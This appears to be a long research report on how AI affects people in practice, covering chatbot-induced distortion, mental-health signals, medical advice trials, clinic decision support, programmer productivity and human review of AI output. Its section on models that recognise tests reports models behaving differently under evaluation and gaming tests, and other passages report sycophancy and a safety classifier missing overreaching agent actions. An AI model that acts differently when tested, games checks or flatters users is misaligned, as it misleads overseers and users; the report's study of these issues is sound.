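Sharma and colleagues regard these figures as a lower bound, since someone who regrets a message a month later has little reason to go back and tell the chatbot. But the figures could also be too high as a measure of the harm Claude caused, because a man who already believed his neighbours were spying on him might have confronted them anyway.

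User complaints would reveal few of these cases. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, for all three kinds. Ratings fell below average when users showed signs of having acted or judged against their own values. But users who had adopted false beliefs still gave above-average ratings, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false.

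Developers also use people's preferences to train models, and in 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, which scores possible answers during training, on 360 artificial conversations that invited disempowering replies. Choosing the answers it scored highest didn't change the share of disempowering replies much. This kind of training may therefore not create the problem, but it doesn't remove it.

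The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers could not tell whether the cause was a change in Claude, in its users, or in the kind of conversation people rate.

### Users in distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated the share of users who show signs of serious mental health problems in a given week. ChatGPT then had about 800 million weekly users, so those shares amount to 560,000 people with signs of psychosis or mania and 1.2 million with signs of suicidal planning, the totals reported by the Australian Psychological Society. The last column below applies the same shares to the 1.2 billion weekly users of autumn 2026.

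| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | People, at 800 million users | People, at 1.2 billion users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 840,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |

The shares may have changed since then. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) and *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) give no new ones. The rows overlap because some people show more than one sign, so adding them up would count those people more than once.

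These percentages are the share of users who show a condition, whatever its cause. ChatGPT fails only when it answers such a person badly, for example by agreeing that aircraft are stealing their thoughts. OpenAI did not publish the share of these conversations that go wrong. It reported only that an update to GPT-5 had reduced undesired responses in real use by 65% for psychosis and mania, 65% for suicide and self-harm, and about 80% for emotional reliance, compared with the August 2025 version. Without the failure rate before the update, nobody outside the company can work out how many people received a bad answer before or after it.

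ChatGPT's weekly users grew by half between October 2025 and autumn 2026. If everything else had stayed the same, the total number of undesired responses would still have fallen by almost half in the two categories where the rate fell by 65%.

OpenAI's tests on difficult conversations mostly showed similar improvements. In more than 1,000 test conversations about psychosis, mania and similar problems, the share of acceptable responses rose from 27% to 92%. That cut undesired responses by 89%, much more than the 65% in real use. For suicide and self-harm, acceptable responses rose from 77% to 91%, which cut undesired responses by 61%, close to the result in real use. OpenAI chose conversations on which its models tended to fail, so these percentages are not the failure rates that ordinary users face.

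Clinicians who compared the updated model with the older GPT-4o found 39% to 52% fewer undesired answers. They agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, so what counts as a good answer is partly a matter of opinion. In its May update, OpenAI reported that safe responses in long test conversations about suicide and self-harm had improved by a further 50%. All of these results concern what ChatGPT wrote, and OpenAI did not report what happened to users afterwards.

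### Whether the chatbot made a difference

Any service with a billion users will have many who are psychotic or suicidal, and OpenAI observes that such distress exists in every society. In US government surveys, a little over 1% of adults say they made a suicide plan in the past year. If the figure is exactly 1% and each person's planning lasts one week, about 0.02% of adults are planning suicide in an average week. If planning lasts eight weeks, the share is 0.15%, the same as OpenAI's estimate.

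OpenAI's figure is within the range one might expect if ChatGPT caused no suicidal planning, so the figure alone is not evidence that it causes any. But this comparison cannot show that ChatGPT has no effect, because its users differ from American adults in age and country, many people never tell a chatbot about such plans, and lonely or troubled people may use it more than others.

Estimating the effect requires knowing what these people would have done without a chatbot. Some would have called a friend or a crisis line, and others would have told no one. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) examined about 38,000 conversations in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. In 22% of them, people mentioned having sought support elsewhere, including from family, professionals and websites. Some said they were using AI because they could not reach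 or afford a professional, so their alternative to Claude's advice may have been no advice. Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot tell from transcripts whether Claude changed anyone's mind or whom people would have asked instead.

Nobody has published a measurement of how often ChatGPT's bad responses make things worse or how often its good ones lead people to get help, so the overall effect could be good or bad. To illustrate with invented rates, suppose that 5% of the 1.2 million people with signs of suicidal planning receive a bad response, and that this makes things worse for 2% of those who do. ChatGPT would then harm 1,200 people. If good responses led 1% of the others to get help they would not otherwise have sought, it would help 11,400. But if bad responses made things worse for 20% instead of 2%, it would harm 12,000 people, slightly more than it helped.

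Courts are now considering whether ChatGPT harmed individual users. According to OpenAI's February update, several mental health lawsuits over the chatbot have been combined into one proceeding in California. A verdict might establish that ChatGPT contributed to one person's death, but it would not show how often its conversations contribute to deaths or prevent them.

### Why rare cases are hard to count

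Cases are hard to count because no one can read billions of messages, so companies have to rely on automatic detectors. OpenAI estimated that 0.01% of messages, or 100 in every million, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Suppose a detector flags 90% of the messages that show such signs (its sensitivity) and correctly ignores 99% of the messages that don't (its specificity).

In a million messages containing 100 real cases, this detector flags 90 of the real cases. It also flags 1% of the other 999,900, which adds about 10,000 false alarms. Fewer than one flag in 100 is correct, so anyone who counted every flag as a real case would overestimate the number of real cases about a hundredfold.

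If researchers know the detector's error rates, they can subtract the expected false alarms from the total number of flags. But a small mistake in those rates can ruin the estimate. If the specificity is 99.01% rather than the assumed 99%, there will be about 9,900 false alarms and 90 correct flags, for a total of 9,990. Subtracting the expected 10,000 false alarms gives an estimate of minus ten cases.

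For half of the flags to be correct, the specificity would have to be about 99.99%, which means wrongly flagging about 1 in 10,000 harmless messages. By the rule of three, a developer would have to test the detector on 30,000 harmless messages without a false alarm to be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than that.

False alarms are more of a problem when counting users instead of messages. If a detector wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 harmless messages, and one flag is enough to count a person as at risk, someone who sends 50 harmless messages a week has a 0.5% chance of being counted by mistake that week. That is more than three times the 0.15% that OpenAI reported for suicidal planning. OpenAI presumably uses a stricter method, but it did not publish its detector's error rates with the estimates. It said it has to accept some false positives to catch a useful share of the real cases,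 and warned that its estimates could change materially as its methods improve.

A common remedy is to screen conversations with a detector that needs little compute, then examine the flagged ones more carefully. The Claude study did this with two models. The first missed slightly more than 10% of the conversations with moderate or severe signs. The second came within one level of a human's rating more than 95% of the time, but severe cases are so rare that even one-level errors can noticeably change their count. About 1 conversation in 245 had moderate potential for reality distortion. If the model had mistakenly rated 5% of those as severe, they would make up more than a quarter of all the severe cases.

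People can do the second check instead, but 10,000 false alarms per million messages would overwhelm almost any team. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny OpenAI team that cannot keep up with the disturbing messages it has to read.

### Where most of the cases come from

The British epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose argued in 1985 that a large number of people at small risk may produce more cases of a disease than a small number at high risk. For the same reason, looking for harm mainly among the most vulnerable AI users could miss most of the cases.

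Suppose a million users of a chatbot each have a 1 in 100 chance of serious harm in a year, while a billion others each have a 1 in 50,000 chance. People in the small group face 500 times the risk, but they account for 10,000 cases, half as many as the large group's 20,000. A developer who completely protected every high-risk user would prevent only a third of the cases.

Anthropic's study of personal guidance provides a real example, though of the model's behaviour rather than injury. Claude agreed with or praised users too readily (sycophancy) in 38% of conversations about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships. Relationships still produced the most sycophantic conversations of any topic, about 1,100 of the roughly 3,400 in the sample, because many more people asked about them. Anthropic therefore directed its new training at relationship advice.

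A common use of AI can produce fewer failures than a less common use with a higher failure rate. In the study by Sharma and colleagues, software development made up about 40% of conversations but added little to the total number of cases of potential disempowerment, because its rate was close to zero. Relationships and lifestyle made up less than 8% of conversations but had a rate of about 8%.

Rose's argument also affects the choice of safeguard. A company can try to identify people at high risk and treat them differently, which depends on a detector with the problems described above. Or it can change how the model answers everyone, which also reaches people a detector would miss but risks making ordinary answers worse. OpenAI has done both. Its October 2025 update changed ChatGPT's default model for all users. In May 2026 it described "safety summaries", short notes about earlier warning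 signs that the model keeps for a limited time and uses only for serious safety concerns. In the company's tests of everyday chats, users had no meaningful preference between responses with and without the summaries.

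## Do test results predict what happens when people use AI in practice?

Test scores have been a poor guide to what people achieve with AI. In a British experiment, three language models working alone identified likely medical conditions far more often than members of the public who used them. But one of those models, OpenAI's GPT-4o, reduced errors in Kenyan clinics that had built it into their patient records. Most of the studies in this section compare people who had AI with people who did not. This comes closer to measuring harm and benefit than the counts in the previous section, which mostly covered what models wrote.

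### Medical advice for the public

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student who gets a sudden, very severe headache. Participants read one or two of them, listed conditions that might explain the symptoms, and chose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which for most was an internet search or their own knowledge. They collected 600 answers from each of the four groups.

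Given the full scenarios directly, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2%. The control group, who used their usual methods, chose the right action about as often as the chatbot users and were better at naming conditions, with odds of success 1.76 times as high. If a third of the chatbot users named a relevant condition, about 47% of the control group did. So people were worse at naming conditions when they used a chatbot, even though the models' own scores gave reason to expect a large benefit.

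The transcripts show where the information went missing:

| Stage | Cases with a relevant condition |
|---|---|
| The model reads the full scenario | 95% |
| The model names one while talking to a participant | 69% |
| The participant names one in the final answer | under 34.5% |

About 26 percentage points of the drop occurred before the model had named a relevant condition, mainly because the model had only what the participant typed. Bean and colleagues read a random sample of 30 conversations. In 16 of them, the first message left out important symptoms, and only 7 of those 16 users mentioned more symptoms later. The models were also inconsistent. Two participants described a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

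The larger loss, at least 34 points, came after the model had given a correct suggestion. The models offered an average of 2.21 possible conditions per conversation, and only 34% of these were correct. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 38.7% were correct, little better than if they had picked from the model's suggestions at random.

Existing tests did not predict any of this. Bean and colleagues gave the models 236 medical exam questions on the same conditions, and the models mostly reached the usual pass mark of 60%. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions for a scenario in which fewer than 20% of its human users succeeded. The researchers also replaced the participants with a language model playing the patient, a cheap method that developers often use. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time. The scenarios they found hard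 were unrelated to the ones real people found hard, so a developer relying on them would have looked for problems in the wrong scenarios.

The participants were not ill, and someone in real pain might describe the symptoms either more or less carefully than they did. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but are unsure whether real users would benefit.

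### Help built into a clinic's routine

Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, used GPT-4o in a tool called AI Consult. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship. Whenever an officer finishes a field in the electronic record, the tool reads the notes and shows a green tick, a yellow bell that the officer may open, or a red warning that the officer must acknowledge before going on. The officer still makes every decision but doesn't have to ask for advice or work out what to tell the model. An earlier version, which worked only when someone clicked a button, was used in about 60% of visits.

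*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) compared 39,849 visits to 15 Penda clinics between January and April 2025. Penda had randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each clinic to receive the AI tool. A panel of 108 physicians rated the notes from 5,666 of the visits without knowing which had involved AI. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. At that rate, the tool would prevent about one treatment error for every 14 visits, or roughly 29,000 a year across Penda's 400,000 annual visits.

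These results come from the second part of the study. In the first month, the tool had made much less difference to diagnosis and treatment:

| Type of error | Reduction in the first month | Reduction from March onwards |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 16.7% | 31.8% |
| Ordering tests | 13.8% | 10.3% |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% | 16.0% |
| Treatment | 4.3% | 12.7% |

The first-month figures for diagnosis and treatment are small enough to be due to chance. The tool also ran silently for the control group, so Penda could see how many visits ended with a red warning unresolved. At the start, 35 to 40% of visits in both groups did, so clinicians who could see the warnings were hardly acting on them.

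Staff watched clinicians at work and found several reasons. The tool answered much more slowly when the whole group used it at once, a problem that had not appeared in testing. Some clinicians also wrote their notes late, when the patient might already have gone to collect the medicine. Penda rewrote the software to answer in less than three seconds on average and asked clinicians to write their notes during the visit. It also appointed respected colleagues to coach others and showed each clinician how often they left warnings unresolved compared with their peers. The share of visits with an unresolved red warning then fell to 20% in the group with the tool and stayed at about 40% in the group without it.

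Korom and colleagues treat the improvement as evidence for this kind of active support. That is plausible, but Penda changed the software and the coaching at around the same time, and the clinicians also had a month's practice by then. The uncertainty ranges for the two periods also overlap. A trial that gave the coaching to only some clinics would separate these explanations.

The evidence that patients benefited is also weaker than the evidence that the notes improved. The physicians who rated the visits saw only the written record, and a tool that prompts for missing details will produce fuller records even if care stays the same. When two physicians rated the same visit, they agreed on whether it contained an error only somewhat more often than they would by chance. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other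 group. That difference could easily be due to chance, and more than 60% of patients did not answer. Penda found no case in which the tool's advice had caused harm. OpenAI paid for the study, and several of its employees were among the researchers.

Sweden's MASAI trial measured something closer to patients' health. Two radiologists there normally read each screening mammogram. The trial included 105,934 women aged 40 to 74, and a commercial AI system scored the mammograms of half the women from 1 to 10 for risk. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, one radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that this procedure found 29% more cancers and reduced radiologists' reading work by 44%.

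Finding more cancers does not always help, because some would never have made the woman ill. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (2026), by Gommers and colleagues, therefore reports the trial's final results in terms of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening and the next one. HealthDay (2026) gives the rates as 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, or roughly 82 cancers against 93 in groups of about 53,000 women. Chance could explain a difference of 11, so the 12% "cut" in AusDoc's headline is less certain than it sounds. The trial was designed to show that the AI procedure was not meaningfully worse, and it did so with little more than half the reading work.

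How the hospitals used the score may matter as much as its accuracy. Bean and colleagues cite an experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues in which radiologists who received AI advice on chest X-rays did no better than those without it, and both did worse than the AI alone. In MASAI, the score also determined how many radiologists looked at each image, so it affected the outcome even if a radiologist ignored it.

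But building a model into hospital software does not guarantee a benefit. Wong and colleagues (2021) tested a widely used sepsis warning system, made by the health records company Epic, on patients at a Michigan hospital. The system missed about two-thirds of the patients who developed sepsis, while raising alerts for 18% of all patients admitted. It performed much worse than Epic had reported.

### Programmers who felt faster

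Researchers have followed the effect of AI on software from single tasks to finished products. Early laboratory experiments found large gains. In one, programmers with an AI assistant were 56% faster at building a very simple web server. The exercise was self-contained and had many published examples, which the model had probably seen in training.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, ran a trial of AI on ordinary programming work, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). The researchers recruited 16 programmers who had worked for an average of five years on large, well-known software projects. The programmers listed 246 tasks they needed to do anyway, which took two hours on average. The researchers then randomly decided whether AI was allowed on each task. When it was, most programmers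 used Cursor, a code editor, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

The programmers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%. Afterwards they thought it had cut that time by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI. Experts in economics and machine learning were further off, having predicted reductions of 39% and 38%.

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes and found evidence for five. Many of the likely causes are specific to the setting, in which programmers who knew their code very well worked on projects with strict standards and an average of 1.1 million lines of code. The result is therefore weak evidence about beginners, new projects or later models. But it shows that people can think AI is helping them when it is hindering them, which matters because many companies have little evidence besides such impressions.

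AI's growing popularity created a problem for a repeat of the trial. METR's update of February 2026 describes a second experiment, begun in August 2025, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. The ten who had also been in the first trial were 18% faster with AI, with a plausible range of 38% faster to 9% slower. The 47 newcomers were 4% faster, with a plausible range of 15% faster to 9% slower.

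METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Many programmers refused to take part because they would have had to do half of their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part held back some tasks for the same reason. One said he avoided submitting tasks that would take him twenty hours but that AI could finish in two, and another completed none of the tasks he had to do without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people choosier. Some programmers ran several AI agents at once and worked on something else while they waited, which made it unclear how long each task took.

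The tasks where AI helped most were therefore the most likely to be missing from the data. The same could happen in other fields. Once most people in an occupation depend on a tool, researchers struggle to find anyone willing to work without it, and they lose the comparison they need to estimate its harms and benefits.

### From more code to finished software

Even a reliable measurement of one task would not show how much more an organisation produces with AI. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub, the website where much of the world's software is developed. They compared each programmer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools. They studied three successive generations of tools: autocomplete, which suggests the next few lines of code;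 agents that write code alongside the programmer; and agents that carry out a whole task alone.

The effects of all three together became smaller at each stage towards a finished product:

| Measure of output | Level after adopting all three kinds of tool (1 = no AI) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes proposed for review) | 2.5 |
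| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (versions published for use) | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180% but releases by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to bottlenecks. AI writes the code, but people still review it, combine it with other work and decide when to release it. If these steps don't speed up, the extra code waits in a queue.

They describe this with a production function, an equation that gives the output from a combination of inputs. Its most important number is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input can make up for less of another. A value of zero means that it can't do so at all, as with left and right shoes. Demirer and colleagues estimate 0.25 for code and the human effort that follows it. In a simplified version with one stage and equal weights,

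output = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where A is the amount of code, H is the human effort at the next step, and both start at 1. The power −3 corresponds to an elasticity of 0.25. If A doubles and H stays the same, output rises by 21%. If A rises to 2.8, output rises by 24%, and even with unlimited code it never rises by more than 26%. Doubling both inputs doubles the output. On these numbers, a company that already has plenty of AI-written code would gain much more from faster review than from a better coding model, provided that the faster review is still thorough.

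Demirer and colleagues also looked at how much people used new apps from four large marketplaces, including Apple's App Store and Google Play. The number of new apps had generally grown since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not increased in any of the four. Either many of the additional apps were poor, or people needed more time to find them.

Estimates of harm also depend on whether one counts commits or releases. If each commit were as likely to contain a security flaw as before, the number of flawed commits would rise by 180%. The number of flawed releases might rise much less, because many commits never reach the public. But it could still rise by more than 30% if reviewers, with more code to read, miss a larger share of the flaws.

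The study was not a randomised trial, and people may adopt an AI tool just before a busy period. Demirer and colleagues partly address this by matching programmers on their activity over the previous 12 weeks and by checking that tools without AI did not produce the same pattern. Their data include little about code quality and do not cover software that companies write only for themselves, where the bottlenecks could be different.

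### What newer models change

GPT-4o and the Claude models in METR's first trial are far behind the systems available at the end of 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that models are rapidly getting better at the kinds of task involved in AI research. METR earlier found that the length of the tasks leading models could complete doubled every four months, and some abilities are still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Such programmers are therefore unlikely to experience a 19% slowdown today.

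Evidence from practice supports the same conclusion but is less precise. In METR's May 2026 survey of people who use AI in their work, the median respondent reported working three times as fast. The typical reported increase in the value of the work was smaller, at 1.4 to 2 times, which would make sense if people spend some of the time they save on less important tasks. METR's employees, who knew about the slowdown in the first trial, gave the lowest estimates of value of any group in the survey.

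Epoch AI, a research organisation, examined the public code of OpenAI's programming tool Codex instead of relying on self-reports. On a small but growing share of days, a single contributor produced changes that three AI models estimated would have taken an experienced programmer more than 24 hours without AI. OpenAI is unusually good at using AI, so other companies may see smaller effects.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI speeds up the company's own research. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and observed no bottleneck that would stop it from continuing, in contrast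 to the strong bottlenecks on GitHub. A company that can reorganise its work around AI may remove constraints that volunteers on scattered projects can't, or the newer models may be able to do more of the later steps themselves. Outsiders can check little of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

Better models have not closed the gap on every kind of work. Newsroom America describes two exercises in judgment from the study by Kinniment and colleagues. In one, models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model intensively on tasks where a computer can check the answer, and these are also the easiest tasks to put into a benchmark. Scores may therefore rise fastest on the kinds of work where AI is already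 strongest, and make it look better at other work than it is.

None of these studies repeats the experiment by Bean and colleagues with the models of late 2026. A newer model could ask better questions and offer one clear recommendation instead of two or three possibilities, which would address both losses that Bean and colleagues found. Another trial with real people could settle fairly cheaply whether it does so with frightened or impatient users, since the first trial paid each participant £2.25.

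### Models that recognise a test

Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" for the failure of test results to predict reliably how useful or risky a system will be in practice. In the cases above, the exercises were unlike the real work, users left out facts or ignored correct advice, or organisations could not use the extra output. The models' own behaviour is another cause. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so developers could miss dangerous capabilities before release.

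Suppose an AI agent breaks a safety rule in 2% of real tasks, but recognises 90% of tests and always obeys the rule in those. Testers will then see violations in only 0.2% of their tests, a tenth of the true rate. Running more tests helps to find rare failures, but here it would only make the estimate of the wrong rate more precise. Testers need tasks that the model can't distinguish from real ones, which is one reason for the growing interest in tests built from records of actual use.

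Loopholes in tests, by contrast, inflate scores. A model that finds the answers to a programming test in a hidden file, or writes code that passes the automatic checks without solving the problem, gets credit for an ability it may not have. A company that buys the model because of its score will gain less than it expected. The model might also take such shortcuts at work, in which case the test would have overstated its usefulness and understated its potential for harm.

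### When tests are too pessimistic

Tests can also understate a benefit. At Penda, physicians found a treatment error in 68% of the visits that ended with a red warning about treatment, but also in 34% of those that ended with a green tick. Those figures describe a mediocre error detector, but the tool still reduced errors because clinicians could easily ignore a bad warning, and a good one sometimes changed what they prescribed. Over the study, the share of visits in which AI Consult's first response was red also fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with the tool, apparently because they learned what would trigger a warning. A test on stored records could not have detected that learning. Similarly, in MASAI, comparing the AI's accuracy with a radiologist's would not have shown how much reading time the hospitals could save.

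Harm can also be smaller than a test suggests. Some benchmarks, including the one that produced the 9% error rate for Google's search summaries, consist of questions chosen because models get them wrong. People catch some mistakes as well, and a few participants in the British experiment steered a chatbot away from an error.

The loss of information between model and user may reduce some of the most serious risks. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. If novices with bad intentions get as little of a model's knowledge as the participants who asked about headaches did, such tests overstate the danger. But those participants had little at stake and dealt with at most two scenarios each. Someone who works on a weapon for months has time to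 learn which questions to ask, and may use a newer model that needs less prompting.

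## What happens to human checking and skill when AI becomes part of the job?

In most workplaces that use AI, someone checks the output before it takes effect, as the clinicians at Penda and the radiologists in the MASAI trial did. A model's error then gets through only if the reviewer misses it. This protection can weaken after a system is introduced, because people adjust how closely they look and may, over time, lose some of the skill they need to spot mistakes.

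### Errors that get past the reviewer

With a reviewer in place, the number of errors that take effect is

undetected errors = number of tasks × AI error rate × share of errors the reviewer misses

Suppose an insurer gives a model 10,000 claims a year. The model gets 10% of them wrong, and the staff, who have learned to distrust it, miss 10% of its errors. That leaves 100 undetected errors. A few years later, a better model handles 200,000 claims a year and gets only 1% wrong, but the staff now miss 60% of the errors, which leaves 1,200. The risk of an undetected error per claim has fallen from 1% to 0.6%, but the number of undetected errors has risen twelvefold. If the staff had stayed as careful as before, there would have been 200.

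Customers may still be better off. If employees used to process the other 190,000 claims by hand and left an error in 2% of them, the old total was 3,900 errors. The rise from 100 to 1,200 means more harm only if nobody did the extra work before, or if people made fewer errors doing it.

Reviewers who check less as a model improves are not necessarily careless. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, worked out how long a reviewer should look if the aim is to save as much time as possible overall. In his main example, an error takes five minutes to find on average and ten minutes to repair, but costs someone 600 minutes if it gets through. Another minute of checking finds about a fifth of the errors that remain, and each find saves 590 minutes. Checking therefore stops paying when the chance of a remaining error falls to 5/590, or about 0.85%. That stopping point does not depend on how good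 the model is:

| AI error rate | Best checking time per task | Share of errors missed | Errors that get through in 10,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12 minutes | 8.5% | 85 |
| 3% | 6 minutes | 28% | 85 |
| 1% | 50 seconds | 85% | 85 |
| 0.5% | none | 100% | 50 |

On these assumptions, a better model makes the work faster but no more accurate, until it is so good that checking isn't worthwhile. The number of undetected errors then grows in proportion to use. Making errors easier to find improves accuracy more than a better model does. If the software showed the source beside each figure and cut the search from five minutes to one, checking would remain worthwhile until the error rate fell to 0.17%.

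The table applies to reviewers who know the true error rate. A reviewer who believes the rate is 1% when it is really 10% will check for 50 seconds instead of 12 minutes and let through ten times as many errors. The reviewer appears to save about 12 minutes per task, but other people lose about 46 minutes to the extra errors. Lijo tested this on an AI reviewer rather than on people. When he told it that the drafts contained a tenth as many errors as they really did, it passed a wrong figure in 22.5% of them, compared with none when he gave it the true rate.

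Evidence from people points the same way but is harder to interpret. Lijo cites an experiment in which Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave consultants a task chosen because the model handled it badly. Consultants with AI finished sooner than those without it but were 19 percentage points less likely to be right. They may have trusted the model too much, or seen little reason to check their answers in a low-stakes exercise.

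### Why people stop looking

Automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, is more than a sensible way to save time. Bengio and colleagues describe a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with help from an AI system. Participants corrected the system's wrong suggestions less often when a correction took extra effort. They also corrected them less often when they had a more favourable view of AI in general, although such a view is no evidence that a particular suggestion is right.

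Human checking is less reliable when errors are rare. Psychologists have found that people searching for something uncommon, such as a tumour or a weapon in a suitcase, decide more quickly that nothing is there and miss a larger share of the real cases than they would if such cases were common. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) calls this the prevalence effect and explains why extra reviewers help less than one might expect. Two people who each miss 60% of errors would together miss only 36% if they missed them independently. But both have seen the same long run of correct output, so they tend to miss the same errors, and the combined figure could be close to 60%.

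People also miss many errors when errors are common. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people with at least basic programming skills to complete six short tasks with an AI coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others it failed an automatic check, with a comment explaining the problem. In the last two it passed the check but broke one of the written requirements, and participants could discover this only by reading the code, thinking about the requirements or running their own tests. The instructions warned them that the check covered only basic functions.

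Participants missed these silent defects in 43 of 71 cases, or 61%. In 34 of those 43 cases, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at four or five out of five. Participants who found a defect had spent almost twice as long on the task as those who missed one, 10.8 minutes compared with 5.8. Advanced programmers found 57% of the silent defects and beginners found 17%, but experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

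A visible failure may make people check more carefully for a short time. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a task with a failed check, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. These results fit the idea that a single success is enough to make people less careful, but the 11 cases came from only six people, and the tasks differed in difficulty. Across the whole experiment, participants were about equally likely to catch a silent defect before and after seeing a failure.

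Companies often have people review only the cases in which the model is unsure, and these may be the cases where human review helps least. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which the model was unsure. Seeing the model's suggestions raised people's accuracy by 17 percentage points on the 46 questions it had answered correctly. On the 76 it had answered incorrectly, the suggestions made no clear difference to accuracy, so they did not lead people into errors they would otherwise have avoided. But people still adopted the model's wrong answer more often than not.

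Better displays have not solved this so far. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) designed a screen that lists a task's requirements and the assumptions an agent made. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but their judgments were not meaningfully more accurate.

### What a 93% approval rate means

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, normally asks permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Users accept 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. It also describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

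The approval rate alone can't show whether users are paying attention. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 requests are dangerous. One user reads them all and refuses the 10 dangerous ones, plus 60 harmless ones she would rather handle differently. Another refuses 70 at random without reading any, and on average stops fewer than one of the dangerous ones. Both approve 93%. To tell these users apart, a company would need to know which requests deserved a refusal, for instance by planting some that every careful user should reject. The approval rate does show that the task is monotonous, with about thirteen approvals for every refusal, and people tend to miss rare cases in such conditions.

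Anthropic's auto mode uses a second model, instead of a person, to check the agent's riskier actions and block those the user did not authorise. This classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot mislead it into allowing a bad action. After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in total, a person has to step in.

In a test on 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4%. It also let through 17% of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted, though with so few cases the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. When it missed one, it had usually recognised that the action was dangerous but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. The 52 actions were all refused or flagged afterwards by someone, so the sample omits any that everyone overlooked.

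Anthropic gives no miss rate for people on the same 52 actions, and without it we cannot tell whether the classifier is the better barrier. It considers auto mode a large improvement for users who had turned off all permission requests, and arguably a step backwards for those who read each request carefully. Most users probably fall between the two.

### Twice the code but no larger share reversed

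If people check less as AI produces more, one would expect more bad work to get through. The most detailed study of a single company did not find this. In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized software firm set a goal of doubling the number of code changes per engineer with AI. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 of its developers from January 2024 to April 2026:

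| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Code changes per active developer each month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Changes that at least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Changes on which a human reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Changes that an AI system reviewed | 19% | 84% |

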